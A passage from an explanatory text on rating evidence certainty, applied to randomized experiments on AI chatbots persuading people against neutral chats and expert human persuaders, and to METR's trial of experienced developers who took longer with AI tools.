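A bigger sample reduces imprecision because chance errors tend to cancel out. The width of a confidence interval shrinks with the square root of the number of participants, so four times as many make it half as wide. *Levers* had a large enough sample to show that giving the AI information about a participant added just 0.43 points, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.64. A trial with 400 people per group, Core GRADE's rule of thumb, would probably have missed an effect that small.

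A larger sample doesn't reduce indirectness, because the mismatch between the trial and the question is the same for every participant. Suppose that a conversation moves people 9 points in a paid survey but only 4 in everyday life. A trial of 100 people might give an estimate of 9 points with an interval wide enough to include 4. A trial of 10,000 would give the same estimate with an interval from perhaps 8 to 10. The larger trial would measure the survey effect more precisely, but its interval would exclude the effect in everyday life.

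Some mismatches matter less than they appear to. Prolific users are not typical of the UK population, but weighting the *Levers* sample to match the census on age, sex and education barely changed the main results. The models are out of date, but newer ones are unlikely to be less persuasive. Progress in AI therefore strengthens the claim that AI can persuade, whereas in the biology trials it weakened the claim that AI gives only a small uplift.

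The serious mismatch is the setting, because the researchers paid people to talk to the AI. Both Hackenburg teams doubt that many people would choose to have a long political discussion with a chatbot in their own time. Similarly, in the trial of bowel cancer screening, an invitation helped only those who turned up. If a campaign offered its chatbot to a million voters and 2% used it, a 9.4-point effect on those who did would average less than 0.2 points across everyone. To shift average opinion by 1 point, about 11% would have to take part. For a 1-point shift to still be there after a month, around 30% would have to.

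The before-and-after changes in votes in the US experiment imply that about half of the targeted voters would need to talk to the AI to add 1 point to Harris's support, and about 70% to add 1 point to Trump's. None of these trials measured how many people would agree to talk to it.

### Rating the three outcomes

For each outcome, the question as tested is whether an AI conversation has any effect on Prolific participants. The policy question is whether a conversation with a current AI persuader has any effect on people who encounter it in everyday life. The policy question is easier to answer than what a whole campaign would achieve, because it assumes that people talk to the AI.

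For attitudes measured straight afterwards, the main doubt is that participants may have given the answers they thought were wanted. The invented migraine trial lost a level for a similar bias of unknown size. The *Levers* data limit how large the bias could be here, because politeness would have to be several times larger than the weakest model's effect to account for the whole shift. The certainty that AI conversations change stated attitudes is therefore high. A stricter reviewer would deduct one level for any unblinded self-report and rate it moderate. The certainty that the shift is at least 5 points would also be moderate, because a few points of politeness could put the true effect below that.

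The evidence on attitudes after a month is rated down one level because many participants dropped out, and those who kept their new opinion may have been more likely to stay. There is no deduction for imprecision because both intervals for GPT-4o lie well above zero. The petition result is not rated down, because the outcome is a completed signature and the effect remains clear even under a pessimistic assumption about dropouts.

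For policy, both attitude outcomes lose one level for the paid setting. Votes lose two levels for indirectness, one for the setting and one because a stated intention or a petition signature is only a surrogate for a vote. They lose another for risk of bias, because the direct evidence on candidates comes from people who knew the AI was trying to persuade them and reported their own intentions.

| Claim (all start at high) | Risk of bias | Imprecision | Inconsistency | Indirectness | Publication bias | Certainty |
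|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A conversation changes attitudes straight afterwards | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | High |
| For policy: it does so in everyday life | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | Moderate |
| Some of the change remains after a month | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Moderate |
| For policy: some remains after a month in everyday life | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | Low |
| A conversation makes people more likely to sign a petition | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | High |
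| For policy: a conversation in everyday life changes how people vote | −1 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | Very low |

The last rating would improve most if researchers offered AI conversations to unpaid voters, recorded how many accepted, and checked official records to see who voted. Those records don't include which candidate a person chose, so evidence on vote choice will probably still depend on what people report.

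## Experiments that set AI against expert human persuaders

Experiments whose control group chats about an unrelated topic, such as cats, test whether an AI conversation persuades anyone at all. A campaign that already employs canvassers needs to know whether AI would do better than they do. Testing that requires a control group that talks to human persuaders, and the result depends on how skilled those persuaders are.

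Early trials of this kind used GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 900 people to short online debates against either an ordinary person or the model. When GPT-4 had personal details about the participant, it was the more persuasive opponent 64.4% of the time, not counting ties. *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested written messages on 4,955 people and found that GPT-4 about matched human persuasion experts and beat them on some issues.

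Kobi Hackenburg, Caroline Wagner and colleagues then tested stronger AI models against stronger human persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, they report four preregistered experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 persuadees, the people whose opinions or behaviour a persuader tries to change. The AI persuaders included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

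### Five classes of human persuader

The researchers recruited four groups of people and brought one of them back for coaching, which made five classes in all.

| Persuaders | Number | Hourly pay | Bonuses | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 | £10 for the top 10% | None |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | £24 | £250 to £1,000 for the top four, plus about £8 a conversation | 4 days' notice, 3 hours of practice |
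| Professional canvassers | 19 (opinions), 18 (donations) | £140 | £250 to £1,000 for the top four | 7 days' notice |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | £250 to £1,000 for the top four, plus about £8.50 a conversation | 21 days' notice, 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice |
| Coached elite debaters | 43 of the same 56 | £30 | £250 to £1,000 for the top four, plus about £10 a conversation | About 6 weeks' notice, 16 hours of paid preparation and 7 hours of practice in all, with two 4-hour coaching sessions |

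The selected laypeople were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 Prolific workers who competed in a four-round tournament. Every elite debater had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters also voted on which ten policy issues everyone would argue about, choosing those on which they expected to be most persuasive. The canvassers worked for a UK fundraising firm, and half had held more than about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

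The first three experiments measured opinions in the same way as *Levers*, and the researchers told the AI models to argue with information, the strategy that had worked best in that study. The fourth experiment measured donations. The controls in all four had a neutral chat with an AI.

### What gave the AI away

The researchers call these experiments single-blind because they didn't tell persuadees whether their partner was a person or an AI. In the 2025 experiments published in *Science* and *Nature*, by contrast, researchers warned people that they would be talking to AI, according to Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025).

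Most persuadees probably soon realized whether their partner was an AI, even though they weren't told. The AI began replying within a second and wrote 294 words per reply, while an elite debater took about 95 seconds and wrote 54 words. Persuadees in the first three experiments could also have up to five conversations on different issues, so many could compare a partner who typed like a person with one who didn't. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its replies, persuadees rated it 7.5 points more human-like, so they had noticed the difference.

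Whether this counts as bias depends on the claim. For a claim about AI as it normally behaves, the persuadee's guess is part of the treatment, because a campaign that used AI would also get its speed and length, and voters might well guess what they were talking to. The guess is a problem for the narrower claim that AI's arguments are better than a champion debater's, because some people may defer to a machine they think knows everything, while others may dismiss it. The researchers cite evidence that labelling a message as AI-generated does not make it less persuasive, which suggests that neither reaction is very strong.

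Participants answering to please the researchers is less of a worry here than in a comparison with a neutral chat, because both groups faced a persuader. If anything, people may find it harder to stay unmoved after talking with a human, which would reduce AI's lead.

### Waiting for a human partner

Unlike an AI, a human persuader has to be logged in and free, so the researchers opened the experiments in four-hour windows when the human persuaders were online. This let a computer assign each persuadee on arrival, but those assigned to a human might still have had to wait to be matched, and then wait again for each reply.

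Between 3.5% and 5.0% of persuadees who were matched with a partner left before giving a final answer. In the first and second experiments, people talking to an AI, whether a persuader or the neutral control, were less likely to leave. In the third and fourth, dropout was about equal across groups.

Hackenburg and Wagner's team tested how much unequal dropout could matter with Lee bounds, which give the best and worst cases it allows. For example, if 97% of the AI group finish and 95% of the human group do, the analyst removes the 2% or so of the AI group who moved furthest towards the AI's side and compares the groups again. The analyst then puts them back, removes the 2% who moved least, and repeats the comparison. The true difference should lie between the two results if being assigned to a human made some people leave but made nobody stay who would otherwise have left. AI's lead remained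 above zero even in the worst case.

These checks start at matching, so both the analysis and the attrition rates omit sessions that never produced a pair, although the computer had already assigned those people to a group. An intention-to-treat analysis would have kept them. People who waited for a human were perhaps more patient than average, and patient people may be easier or harder to persuade. But the computer drew a new assignment for each conversation, so the same person often met both kinds of partner, and a lasting trait such as patience would affect both sides of the comparison. The missing sessions therefore seem unlikely to have produced a lead of more than 4 points.

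### The size of the lead depends on the opponent

| Comparator | AI's lead in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Neutral chat | 12.9 |
| Random laypeople | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Selected laypeople | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Coached elite debaters | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |
| Coached elite debaters, with the AI slowed and shortened | 0.0 (−1.7 to 1.6) |

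AI's lead shrinks down the first six rows because its opponents improve, while its own performance hardly changes. Tournament winners with no professional training did about as well as canvassers, which may mean that canvassing skills don't carry over to online chat.

Hackenburg and Wagner's team estimated a separate effect for every human persuader in the first two experiments, counting the coached debaters once before coaching and once after. None of the 318 estimates exceeded AI's. The highest, 9.9 points for a coached debater, was 4.0 points below AI's. The statistical method pulls extreme scores towards the average, which could hide an exceptional persuader. Without that adjustment, three people appeared to beat the AI at the usual level of significance, fewer than the roughly 16 expected by chance alone.

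#### Coaching

The coaching tool let debaters talk to the AI that had beaten them and read the researchers' instructions to it. They could reread their own conversations, see how far each persuadee's opinion had shifted, and see what the AI would have written at any point.

After coaching, the debaters wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more checkable claims, but they were only 1.0 point more persuasive (−0.5 to 2.5). This is a before-and-after comparison, because the researchers coached every debater who returned, and 13 of the original 56 did not return. The comparison between coached debaters and AI was randomized, and AI was 4.1 points more persuasive.

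#### Slowing the AI

In the second experiment, the researchers also limited one version of the AI to the debaters' pace, with replies of about 51 words after a delay of about 92 seconds. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and it did 4.2 points worse than the unrestricted AI (2.8 to 5.5). Its conversations had as many turns as before, so shorter conversations can't explain the drop.

The researchers conclude that AI out-persuades humans largely by delivering more information. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed one about 12. Across the human and AI groups, those that made more claims tended to be more persuasive. But slowing the AI also made it seem more human, which would have made it less persuasive if some persuadees had been deferring to it because it was a machine.

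The claim counts don't quite fit the explanation either. The debaters' 54% rise amounts to 1.6 extra claims, which implies that they went from about three claims to between four and five. The slowed AI made more than twice as many and did no better. The amount of information probably matters a good deal, but the debaters seem to have used each fact more persuasively.

### Donations to Save the Children

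In the fourth experiment, the human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Persuadees could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. The researchers told the AI, Claude Opus 4.6, to explain what individual donations achieve.

The AI's lead over the canvassers was 14.7 points of the bonus, or nearly 15 pence per person. In the first version of the paper, from June 2026, the lead was 10.8 points (6.4 to 15.1). The revised figure is near the top of that interval, so AI was ahead in both versions, but the size of its lead is somewhat uncertain.

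Donations are a better outcome measure than ratings on a slider because a participant who gives to please the researcher loses money by doing so. Still, it is easier to give away part of an unexpected bonus than to commit to a monthly direct debit. The experiment also tested only one model and one charity, so it is stronger evidence about Claude Opus 4.6 than about AI in general.

### Counting conversations and counting people

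The 18,978 conversations are not independent because many involve the same people. The first three experiments had 16,088 conversations but only 4,055 persuadees, or about four conversations each. In the third experiment, 19 canvassers held 975 conversations, or about 51 each, so an unusually charming canvasser would have an advantage in all of his or her conversations.

The design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ, measures the resulting loss of information, where *m* is the number of conversations per persuader and ρ is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between persuaders. If ρ were only 2%, the design effect for the canvassers would be 1 + 50 × 0.02 = 2, and their 975 conversations would carry as much information as about 490 independent ones. If ρ were 5%, the equivalent would be fewer than 300.

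Using the same persuadees repeatedly has a more mixed effect on precision. Four answers from one person give less information about the public than four answers from four people. But if a stubborn person talks to both a human debater and an AI, her stubbornness affects both results, so the difference between them is more precise than if two different people had taken part.

Hackenburg and Wagner's team allowed for both kinds of repetition. Their model predicts a persuadee's final opinion from the starting opinion, the issue, the type of partner and the number of earlier conversations, with separate terms for the individual persuader and the individual persuadee. The intervals in the table above therefore reflect the small number of canvassers. They may be slightly too narrow, because the researchers used a formula suited to large numbers of persuaders. With 19 persuaders, the usual correction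 would widen an interval by about 7%, so an interval of 4.3 to 7.5 would become roughly 4.2 to 7.6.

Even a correct interval covers only the variation among the people recruited. All the canvassers came from one firm in one country.

### Five to ten months later

In September 2026, the researchers contacted persuadees again, five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect on opinions, measured against the neutral chat, had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 15% of its original size. AI's lead over the human persuaders was 1.5 points, so the human persuaders' own effect must have almost vanished. The researchers detected no effect on donations at follow-up, although the money people gave in the original experiment had already gone to the charity.

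This is compatible with opinions continuing to drift back towards where they started, when taken together with *Levers*, where around 40% of the effect remained after one month, but the models and issues differed.

Of the 4,055 persuadees in the first three experiments, 2,782 (69%) answered the follow-up survey. That is a good response rate so long afterwards, but 31% were missing, compared with about 5% in the original experiments. The researchers had not preregistered the follow-up.

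Unequal dropout matters more when the lead is small. Suppose that 70% of the AI group and 68% of the human group had returned, and that final opinions, after allowing for starting ones, had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 20 points. The worst case under Lee's method would cut a 1.5-point lead to almost nothing. The same gap in return rates in the original experiment would have cut the 4.6-point lead over elite debaters only to about 3.6. Chance matters more too. The original interval for that lead was 1.5 points on either side and would be at least 1.8 with 69% of the people, so a lasting lead of 1.5 points over elite debaters alone would be hard to distinguish from zero.

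### Rating the question as tested

The experiments tested whether a frontier AI model, in a text conversation with a paid Prolific participant, changes opinions more than a human persuader does. The certainty that it outperforms elite debaters is high. The interval of 3.1 to 6.1 is well above zero, and neither the unequal losses nor persuadees' guesses about their partner seem able to explain the whole lead. A stricter reviewer would lower the rating by one level because some sessions never produced a pair. Publication bias is undetected, because the researchers registered all four experiments in advance and published their data, and the funder, the UK AI Security Institute, has no product to sell.

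With 5 points as the threshold for an important lead, the conclusion depends on the comparator. Certainty that AI has an important lead is high against a neutral chat, where politeness would have to account for about 8 points of the effect to bring it below 5, and against random laypeople, where the whole interval lies above 5. Certainty is moderate against canvassers or selected laypeople, because the best estimate is above 5 but the interval extends below it. Against elite debaters, the best estimate is 4.6 and the interval reaches 6.1, so there is moderate certainty that AI's lead is smaller than 5 points. When the researchers slowed the AI to a human pace, certainty was high that it and the coached debaters were within 5 points of each other.

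A headline that AI is "more persuasive than humans" could refer to any of these results, and the right comparison depends on the purpose. If a voter would otherwise have heard from nobody, the neutral chat is the right comparator for measuring what AI adds. If AI replaces a volunteer sending text messages, the right comparator is a layperson. For a charity deciding whether to renew its contract with a fundraising firm, it is the canvassers.

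### Do the results carry over to real campaigns?

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that AI's persuasiveness in studies has not carried over to the real world because "AIs can out-debate you, but they can't make you listen". Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also expects influence to be harder to achieve than the experiments suggest. Hackenburg and Wagner's team concede much of this. They note that it is difficult to get unpaid people to talk for 14 minutes, that platforms can keep AI accounts out, and that a message's reach may matter more than its persuasiveness.

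In the same experiment, canvassers moved people 6.9 points and AI moved them 12.8, so a canvasser who got about 1.9 times as many people to stop and talk would have the same total effect as the AI. Nobody has measured whether people are more willing to talk to a canvasser at the door than to a chatbot on a screen, but a difference of that size in either direction would not be surprising.

Typing also put the experts at a disadvantage. A debater who writes 54 words in 95 seconds produces about 34 words a minute, whereas people commonly speak at around 150. In a spoken conversation the human could say about four times as much, and the AI could not talk much faster than the human without becoming hard to follow. If volume explains most of AI's lead, speech should remove much of it. The researchers acknowledge that they tested only text. They also cite experiments in which video was only slightly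 more persuasive than text, but those compared finished political messages, not conversations.

However, campaigns already use text routinely. US campaigns send billions of text messages each election cycle, and parties in India and Brazil rely heavily on WhatsApp. For such campaigns, the experiments are close to the real comparison. The claim that AI would out-persuade an expert texting the same willing person has moderate certainty. It is rated down one level for the paid setting, as the attitude claims from *Levers* were.

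"AI out-persuades experts in real campaigns" is a much broader claim. It covers doorstep and telephone conversations as well as text, and outcomes such as votes or regular donations. The effect also has to last until polling day. The claim loses two levels for indirectness, because the audience, medium and outcome all differ from those in the experiments. It loses a third level because some participants were missing from the follow-up, and a fourth because the estimate of AI's remaining lead was imprecise.

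| Claim (all start at high) | Risk of bias | Imprecision | Inconsistency | Indirectness | Publication bias | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI changes opinions more than random laypeople do, by 5 points or more | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | High |
| AI changes opinions more than elite debaters do | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | High |
| AI's lead over elite debaters is less than 5 points | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Moderate |
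| AI slowed to human pace is within 5 points of coached debaters | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | High |
| AI raises more in donations than canvassers do | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | High |
| AI's lead over experts lasts five to ten months | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Low |
| For policy: AI out-persuades an expert texting the same willing person | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | Moderate |
| For policy: AI out-persuades experts in real campaigns | −1 | −1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | Very low |

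For a government worried about elections, the cost of each conversation may matter more than a 4-point lead over a world champion. At £140 an hour, a 14-minute conversation with a canvasser costs about £33 in pay alone, and a canvasser can hold only one at a time. The slowed AI only tied with coached champions, but it could hold the same conversation with thousands of people at once.

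## The 2025 trial of experienced software developers

AI models can write working code in seconds, so experts and programmers expected them to save programmers a lot of time. The nonprofit METR ran a randomized trial in early 2025 to measure how much time they saved. It told recruits that it particularly wanted to know when AI might greatly speed up AI research, because faster research would produce better models, which could speed up research further.

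*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reported that 16 experienced developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. Afterwards, the developers estimated that AI had cut their time by 20%.

### The developers, their tasks and their tools

The researchers used their own contacts, online forums and the code-hosting site GitHub to recruit regular contributors to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can inspect and propose changes to. Fifty-one people filled in a preliminary survey, and the analysis included 16 developers. On average, these developers had worked on the same project for five years and made 1,500 changes to it. The projects were on average ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code. One was scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library.

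Each developer listed real tasks that the project needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and split long ones into pieces of two hours or less where possible. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. The researchers then used a simulated coin flip to decide whether the developer could use AI on that task. The developers finished 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 with AI forbidden. Tasks took two hours on average, and METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

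On tasks randomly assigned to allow AI, developers could use any AI tool or none. They mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI agent that can search a project, edit files and run commands. METR paid for it and gave every developer a 30-minute training call on how to use it. The most common models were Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best available in February and March 2025, when the developers did most of the work. On tasks assigned to forbid AI, they could not use chatbots, agents or AI autocomplete.

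The developers recorded their screens and reported the active time they spent on each task. They counted the time until they submitted the code for another developer to review, plus any time spent on changes afterward. The outcome is therefore the time needed to produce code that met the project's own standards.

### Assigning tasks within one person

Becker's team had every developer work under both conditions (a within-person design), whereas Active Site assigned each novice to one group for the whole study. Programmers differ greatly in speed, so a trial with eight people in each group might mostly measure which group happened to have the faster people. The within-person design avoids this by comparing each developer with themselves. The novices in Zhang and colleagues' study also alternated between conditions, but only Becker's team assigned the conditions at random.

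Random assignment did not split each developer's tasks evenly, so differences in speed between developers cancel out only roughly. One developer finished nine tasks with AI and two without. If that developer was unusually slow, the extra AI tasks would make AI look slow, so the researchers also had to adjust for developers' speed.

The developers fixed their lists of tasks before the coin flips. Some earlier trials counted output, such as lines of code or pull requests (proposed changes to a project). AI can raise those counts without getting more work done, because it may write wordier code or lead people to split one change into several. With a fixed list, AI can't change the number of tasks, and developers can't pick AI-friendly ones after learning that they may use AI.

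As with the repeated conversations in the debater experiments, 246 results from 16 people carry less information than results from 246 people would. Comparing each developer's tasks with and without AI largely removes differences in general speed, but not differences in how much AI helps or slows each person. The researchers estimated that three-quarters of the developers were slower with AI and the rest were faster. If, for example, the true effect of AI varied between developers with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the average for 16 randomly chosen developers would have a standard error of 20 ÷ √16 = 5 points, however many tasks each did. With 246 developers, that part of the error would be 20 ÷ √246, or 1.3 points.

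The tasks were also unevenly spread among the developers. The five who did the most completed 112 of them, and the one who did the fewest completed two. The trial therefore gave about as much information on differences between people as a trial with 14 developers who each did the same number of tasks.

### The 19% estimate and the 34% ratio

The researchers fitted this equation to the 246 tasks:

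log(time taken) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast time without AI) + error

AI is 1 if the developer could use AI on the task and 0 otherwise. The forecast measures how hard the task looked beforehand, so β compares tasks of similar expected difficulty. Logarithms make the comparison proportional, so a 20-minute task that takes twice as long as forecast counts as much as a four-hour task that does. The researchers convert β to a percentage by calculating e^β − 1, which gives 19% for a β of about 0.174.

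The 95% interval for the increase in task time with AI is 2% to 39%, according to METR (2026). At the point estimate, a task that takes two hours without AI would take about 2 hours 23 minutes with it (95% interval 2 hours 2 minutes to 2 hours 47 minutes).

A simple comparison of average times gives a larger slowdown, 34%. Random assignment happened to give the AI group slightly harder tasks. Before assignment, developers had forecast that these tasks would take 116 minutes on average without AI, compared with 106 minutes for the others. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size, but it still makes AI look slower. Dividing 1.34 by 116/106 leaves about 1.22, so the difference in difficulty explains most of the gap between 34% and 19%. The rest probably comes from the logarithms, because a few very long tasks have more influence on an average in minutes than on an average of logarithms.

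#### Handling repeated developers

The main equation has no separate term for each developer. It uses the forecasts to account for differences between developers, because a developer who was slow or chose large tasks would also forecast long times. When Becker and colleagues added a term for each developer, the estimate was similar.

The interval is harder to justify because it treats the 246 tasks as independent. Becker and colleagues argue that this is reasonable because they assigned AI task by task and did not choose the developers at random. They also calculated intervals that group each developer's tasks together. Most were similar, but one method, which repeatedly resamples developers and then their tasks, gave a somewhat wider interval. In *Effect of AI on programming productivity*, a teaching page on the trial's data, Reinhart (2025) suggests a hierarchical model, which estimates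 the variation between developers separately from the variation between tasks.

How the interval is calculated matters because its lower limit is only 2%. On the logarithmic scale, an interval about an eighth wider would include zero. The published interval suits a claim about these 16 developers, but a claim about experienced developers in general needs an interval that accounts for how the result could vary with a different sample of 16.

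### What could have distorted the result

#### No blinding

Developers can't be blinded to whether they are using an AI agent, and knowing could bias the trial in either direction. They expected AI to help, so if that expectation affected how they recorded their time, it would have made the AI tasks look shorter. The trial found that the AI tasks took longer, so this bias can't explain the result, just as it couldn't in the primaquine trials.

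Developers who knew they were in a study of AI may also have used it more than they should have, which would exaggerate the slowdown. Burckhardt, who took part in the trial, admits in *Using AI in the development of stdlib* that he "may have been a bit overeager about using AI", because he wanted to learn Cursor and was impressed by what it could do. But developers who reported using AI as normal slowed down by a similar amount to those who reported experimenting or using it as much as possible. The groups are small, so this only modestly eases the concern.

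Hourly pay would bias the comparison only if it slowed developers more on AI tasks than on the others. In the discussion of *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a post by another participant, a reader objected that hourly pay might encourage slow work. The researchers had considered a bonus for each finished task, but thought it might lead developers to split up tasks or lower their standards.

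#### Self-reported time

The developers timed themselves, but their times can be checked against their screen recordings. On the tasks with usable recordings, the slowdown was 24% using the reported times and 25% using the length of the recordings. Errors in the developers' timekeeping were therefore too small, or too similar in both groups, to change the estimate much.

Reviewers had not looked at the code for 27 tasks by the end of the study, so the researchers used the average time that developers spent on changes after review as an estimate. They then tried extreme assumptions, adding an hour to every unreviewed task in one group and nothing in the other. The slowdown was 14% when they added the hour to tasks without AI and 23% when they added it to tasks with AI.

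#### The order of tasks

Developers chose the order of their tasks after learning which ones allowed AI. If they did the no-AI tasks while they were fresh and left the AI tasks for the evening, their work with AI would look slower than it otherwise would. Nobody reported doing this, but Becker and colleagues did not see the developers' full working days and could not rule it out.

#### Dropped tasks

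Developers dropped 37 of the 283 tasks (13%) and finished the rest. They never started 13 of the dropped tasks, seven assigned to be done without AI and six with it. Among developers who left no tasks unfinished in this way, the slowdown was 21%, so this loss does little to distort the result.

The other 24 are more worrying because developers abandoned them deliberately. They gave up on 11 because the task was too hard, five because it no longer mattered, and three because someone else had already done it. Becker and colleagues don't report how many of the 24 were in each group. If developers gave up on hard tasks more readily when they couldn't use AI, the remaining no-AI tasks would be easier, and AI would look slower than it was. The equation could not correct for this, because the developers had not foreseen the difficulty when they made their forecasts. The final split of 136 AI-allowed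 tasks to 110 no-AI tasks is in the direction this bias would produce, although a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about one time in ten.

The developers said the AI rules did not affect their decisions to drop tasks, and the researchers reviewed the dropped tasks and agreed. Even if all 11 tasks dropped as too hard were no-AI tasks, by a rough calculation each would have had to take nearly seven times as long as the other no-AI tasks with the same forecast to erase the slowdown. But if each had taken just a quarter longer, the lower end of the interval would have reached zero. The bias is unlikely to have created the slowdown, but it could easily have made the evidence for it look stronger than it is.

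#### Breaking the rules, and leaving AI alone

Reviewers watched 54 recordings of no-AI tasks and found three in which the developer used AI, at least once apparently by accident. The true rate could be higher, because the reviewers started with shorter recordings and developers may behave better when they know they are being recorded. The researchers had also removed one developer for widespread cheating and two whose projects had paused. Removing a developer excludes both their AI and no-AI tasks, so the remaining tasks are still properly randomized.

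Developers did not prompt an AI model in 16.4% of the AI-allowed tasks with usable recordings, although most still had AI autocomplete. They could also use search engines in the no-AI tasks, and some search engines use AI to produce their results. Active Site blocked AI summaries in its control group.

All three problems make the two groups more alike, so they would shrink any measured difference between them. If the slowdown came entirely from the tasks on which people prompted an AI model, those tasks would have taken about 25% longer. The 19% figure is the effect of allowing AI, just as the bowel cancer trial measured the effect of inviting people to screening.

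### Felt speed and measured speed

Before tasks were randomly assigned, the developers' forecasts implied that AI would cut their total time by 24%. In the exit survey, they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%. With AI, the tasks took about one and a half times as long as that estimate implied. Outside experts' forecasts were even less accurate. While the trial was still running, the researchers asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning specialists for forecasts, and paid them more for accurate ones. The economists predicted an average time reduction of 39%, and the machine-learning specialists predicted 38%.

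The developers timed their tasks accurately but badly misjudged AI's effect on their speed. They never did the same task twice, so nobody could observe how long an AI-assisted task would have taken without AI. Each developer also had about 15 tasks of very different lengths, which is too few to notice a 19% difference. The participant who wrote *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* later learned that the estimate of his own speedup ran from −200% to 40%, meaning that AI might have tripled his time or cut it by 40%.

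Developers had no way to measure the difference, so they probably relied on how the work felt. Some said tasks took less effort with AI, and 69% kept using Cursor after the study. Burckhardt, who told the researchers he had been 20% to 30% faster, suggests that memory plays a part. Watching an agent build a working tool in seconds is memorable, while checking and correcting its mistakes is spread over many dull moments. Nate Rush, one of the researchers, said in IBM's *Does AI really make coding faster?* that the study does not fully explain why the gap exists.

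The developers overestimated how much AI would help on average, but they were better at judging tasks against each other. Tasks they expected to take longer usually did, and forecast and actual times had a correlation of 0.59 without AI and 0.64 with it. They could also tell where AI would help most. On tasks where they forecast that AI would save at least a third of the time, it did not slow them down.

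Developers forecast the speedup for each task separately, but their estimate afterwards was cruder, a single figure for the whole study that some gave weeks after their last task. Even so, the finding that developers overestimated the speedup is much less sensitive to small errors than the finding that AI slowed them down. METR (2025) considered titling its main graph "Developers Overestimate Speedup" because the evidence for that claim was stronger.

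Other research shows a similar pattern. In *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, the largest gains come from self-reports and from companies that sell the tools. Independently measured effects are the smallest, about 70 percentage points below the highest. The systematic review *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026) found that studies of perceived productivity were more often positive than studies with objective measures. Developers' survey estimates of the time AI saves them are therefore weak evidence of the time it does save.

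### Twenty-one candidate explanations

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown, using recordings, interviews, surveys and comparisons between subsets of tasks.

| State of the evidence | Possible explanation | Main observation |
|---|---|---|
| Likely contributes | Too much optimism about AI | Developers expected large savings before and after |
| | Familiarity with the project | Slowdown was greater on familiar kinds of task |
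| | Large, complex projects | Developers said AI did worse in them |
| | Unreliable AI output | Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions |
| | Unwritten knowledge of the project | Developers said AI lacked it |
| Unclear | Overuse of AI because of the study | Some admitted it, but normal users also slowed down |
| | Unusual tasks | Ordinary work, but shorter than average |
| | AI making tasks grow | 47% more code per forecast hour, possibly by chance |
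| | Order of tasks | Developers chose it after assignment |
| | Who agreed to take part | Heavy AI users may have stayed away |
| | Trading speed for ease | Some found AI less tiring |
| | Poor first drafts | 15 minutes of changes after review with AI, 9 without |
| | Poor skill with AI tools | No clear improvement in the first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor |
| | Waiting for AI output | About 4% of working time |
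| | Failure to get the best from the models | Cursor generates little text per request |
| Unlikely | Unfamiliar editor | 24% slowdown among those using similar editors for both |
| | Cheating, or not using AI | Three breaches in 54 recordings |
| | Unfinished tasks | 21% slowdown among those with none |
| | Choice of time measure | Recordings gave a similar result |
| | Choice of statistical method | Other methods also found a slowdown |
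| | Outdated models | Developers mostly used the best then available |

Unlike the other factors, some version of excessive optimism is almost necessary to explain the slowdown. Developers could have stopped using the AI whenever they noticed it was slowing them down. If they had all judged this correctly and cared only about speed, the slowdown would have been close to zero. Optimism explains why they kept using AI, but not why it was unhelpful on these tasks.

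Of the explanations for the slowdown, the developers' familiarity with their tasks has the best numerical support. Before randomization, they rated how much experience they had with each type of task and how much they would need to look things up. AI slowed them more on tasks they knew well and could do from memory. Burckhardt's account fits this. Cursor helped him write scripts with a tool whose syntax he rarely uses, but it made no progress on a rule for checking the project's code. He says he should have thrown the code away and started again instead of repeatedly asking the agent to fix it.

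These classifications are tentative. The researchers collected the familiarity ratings for only about half of the tasks, and they warn that the trial was too small for reliable comparisons between subsets. With 21 explanations to check, a few could easily look important by chance.

#### The learning-curve objection

More than half of the developers had never used Cursor before the trial. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) argues that AI tools take much longer to master than most people expect. On this view, the trial mainly measured people who were still learning. The one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience was faster with AI.

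The evidence from the first developer became much weaker after publication, when a second developer told the researchers that he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the study. AI had slowed him down, and counting both developers reduces the estimated speedup from about 25% to roughly zero.

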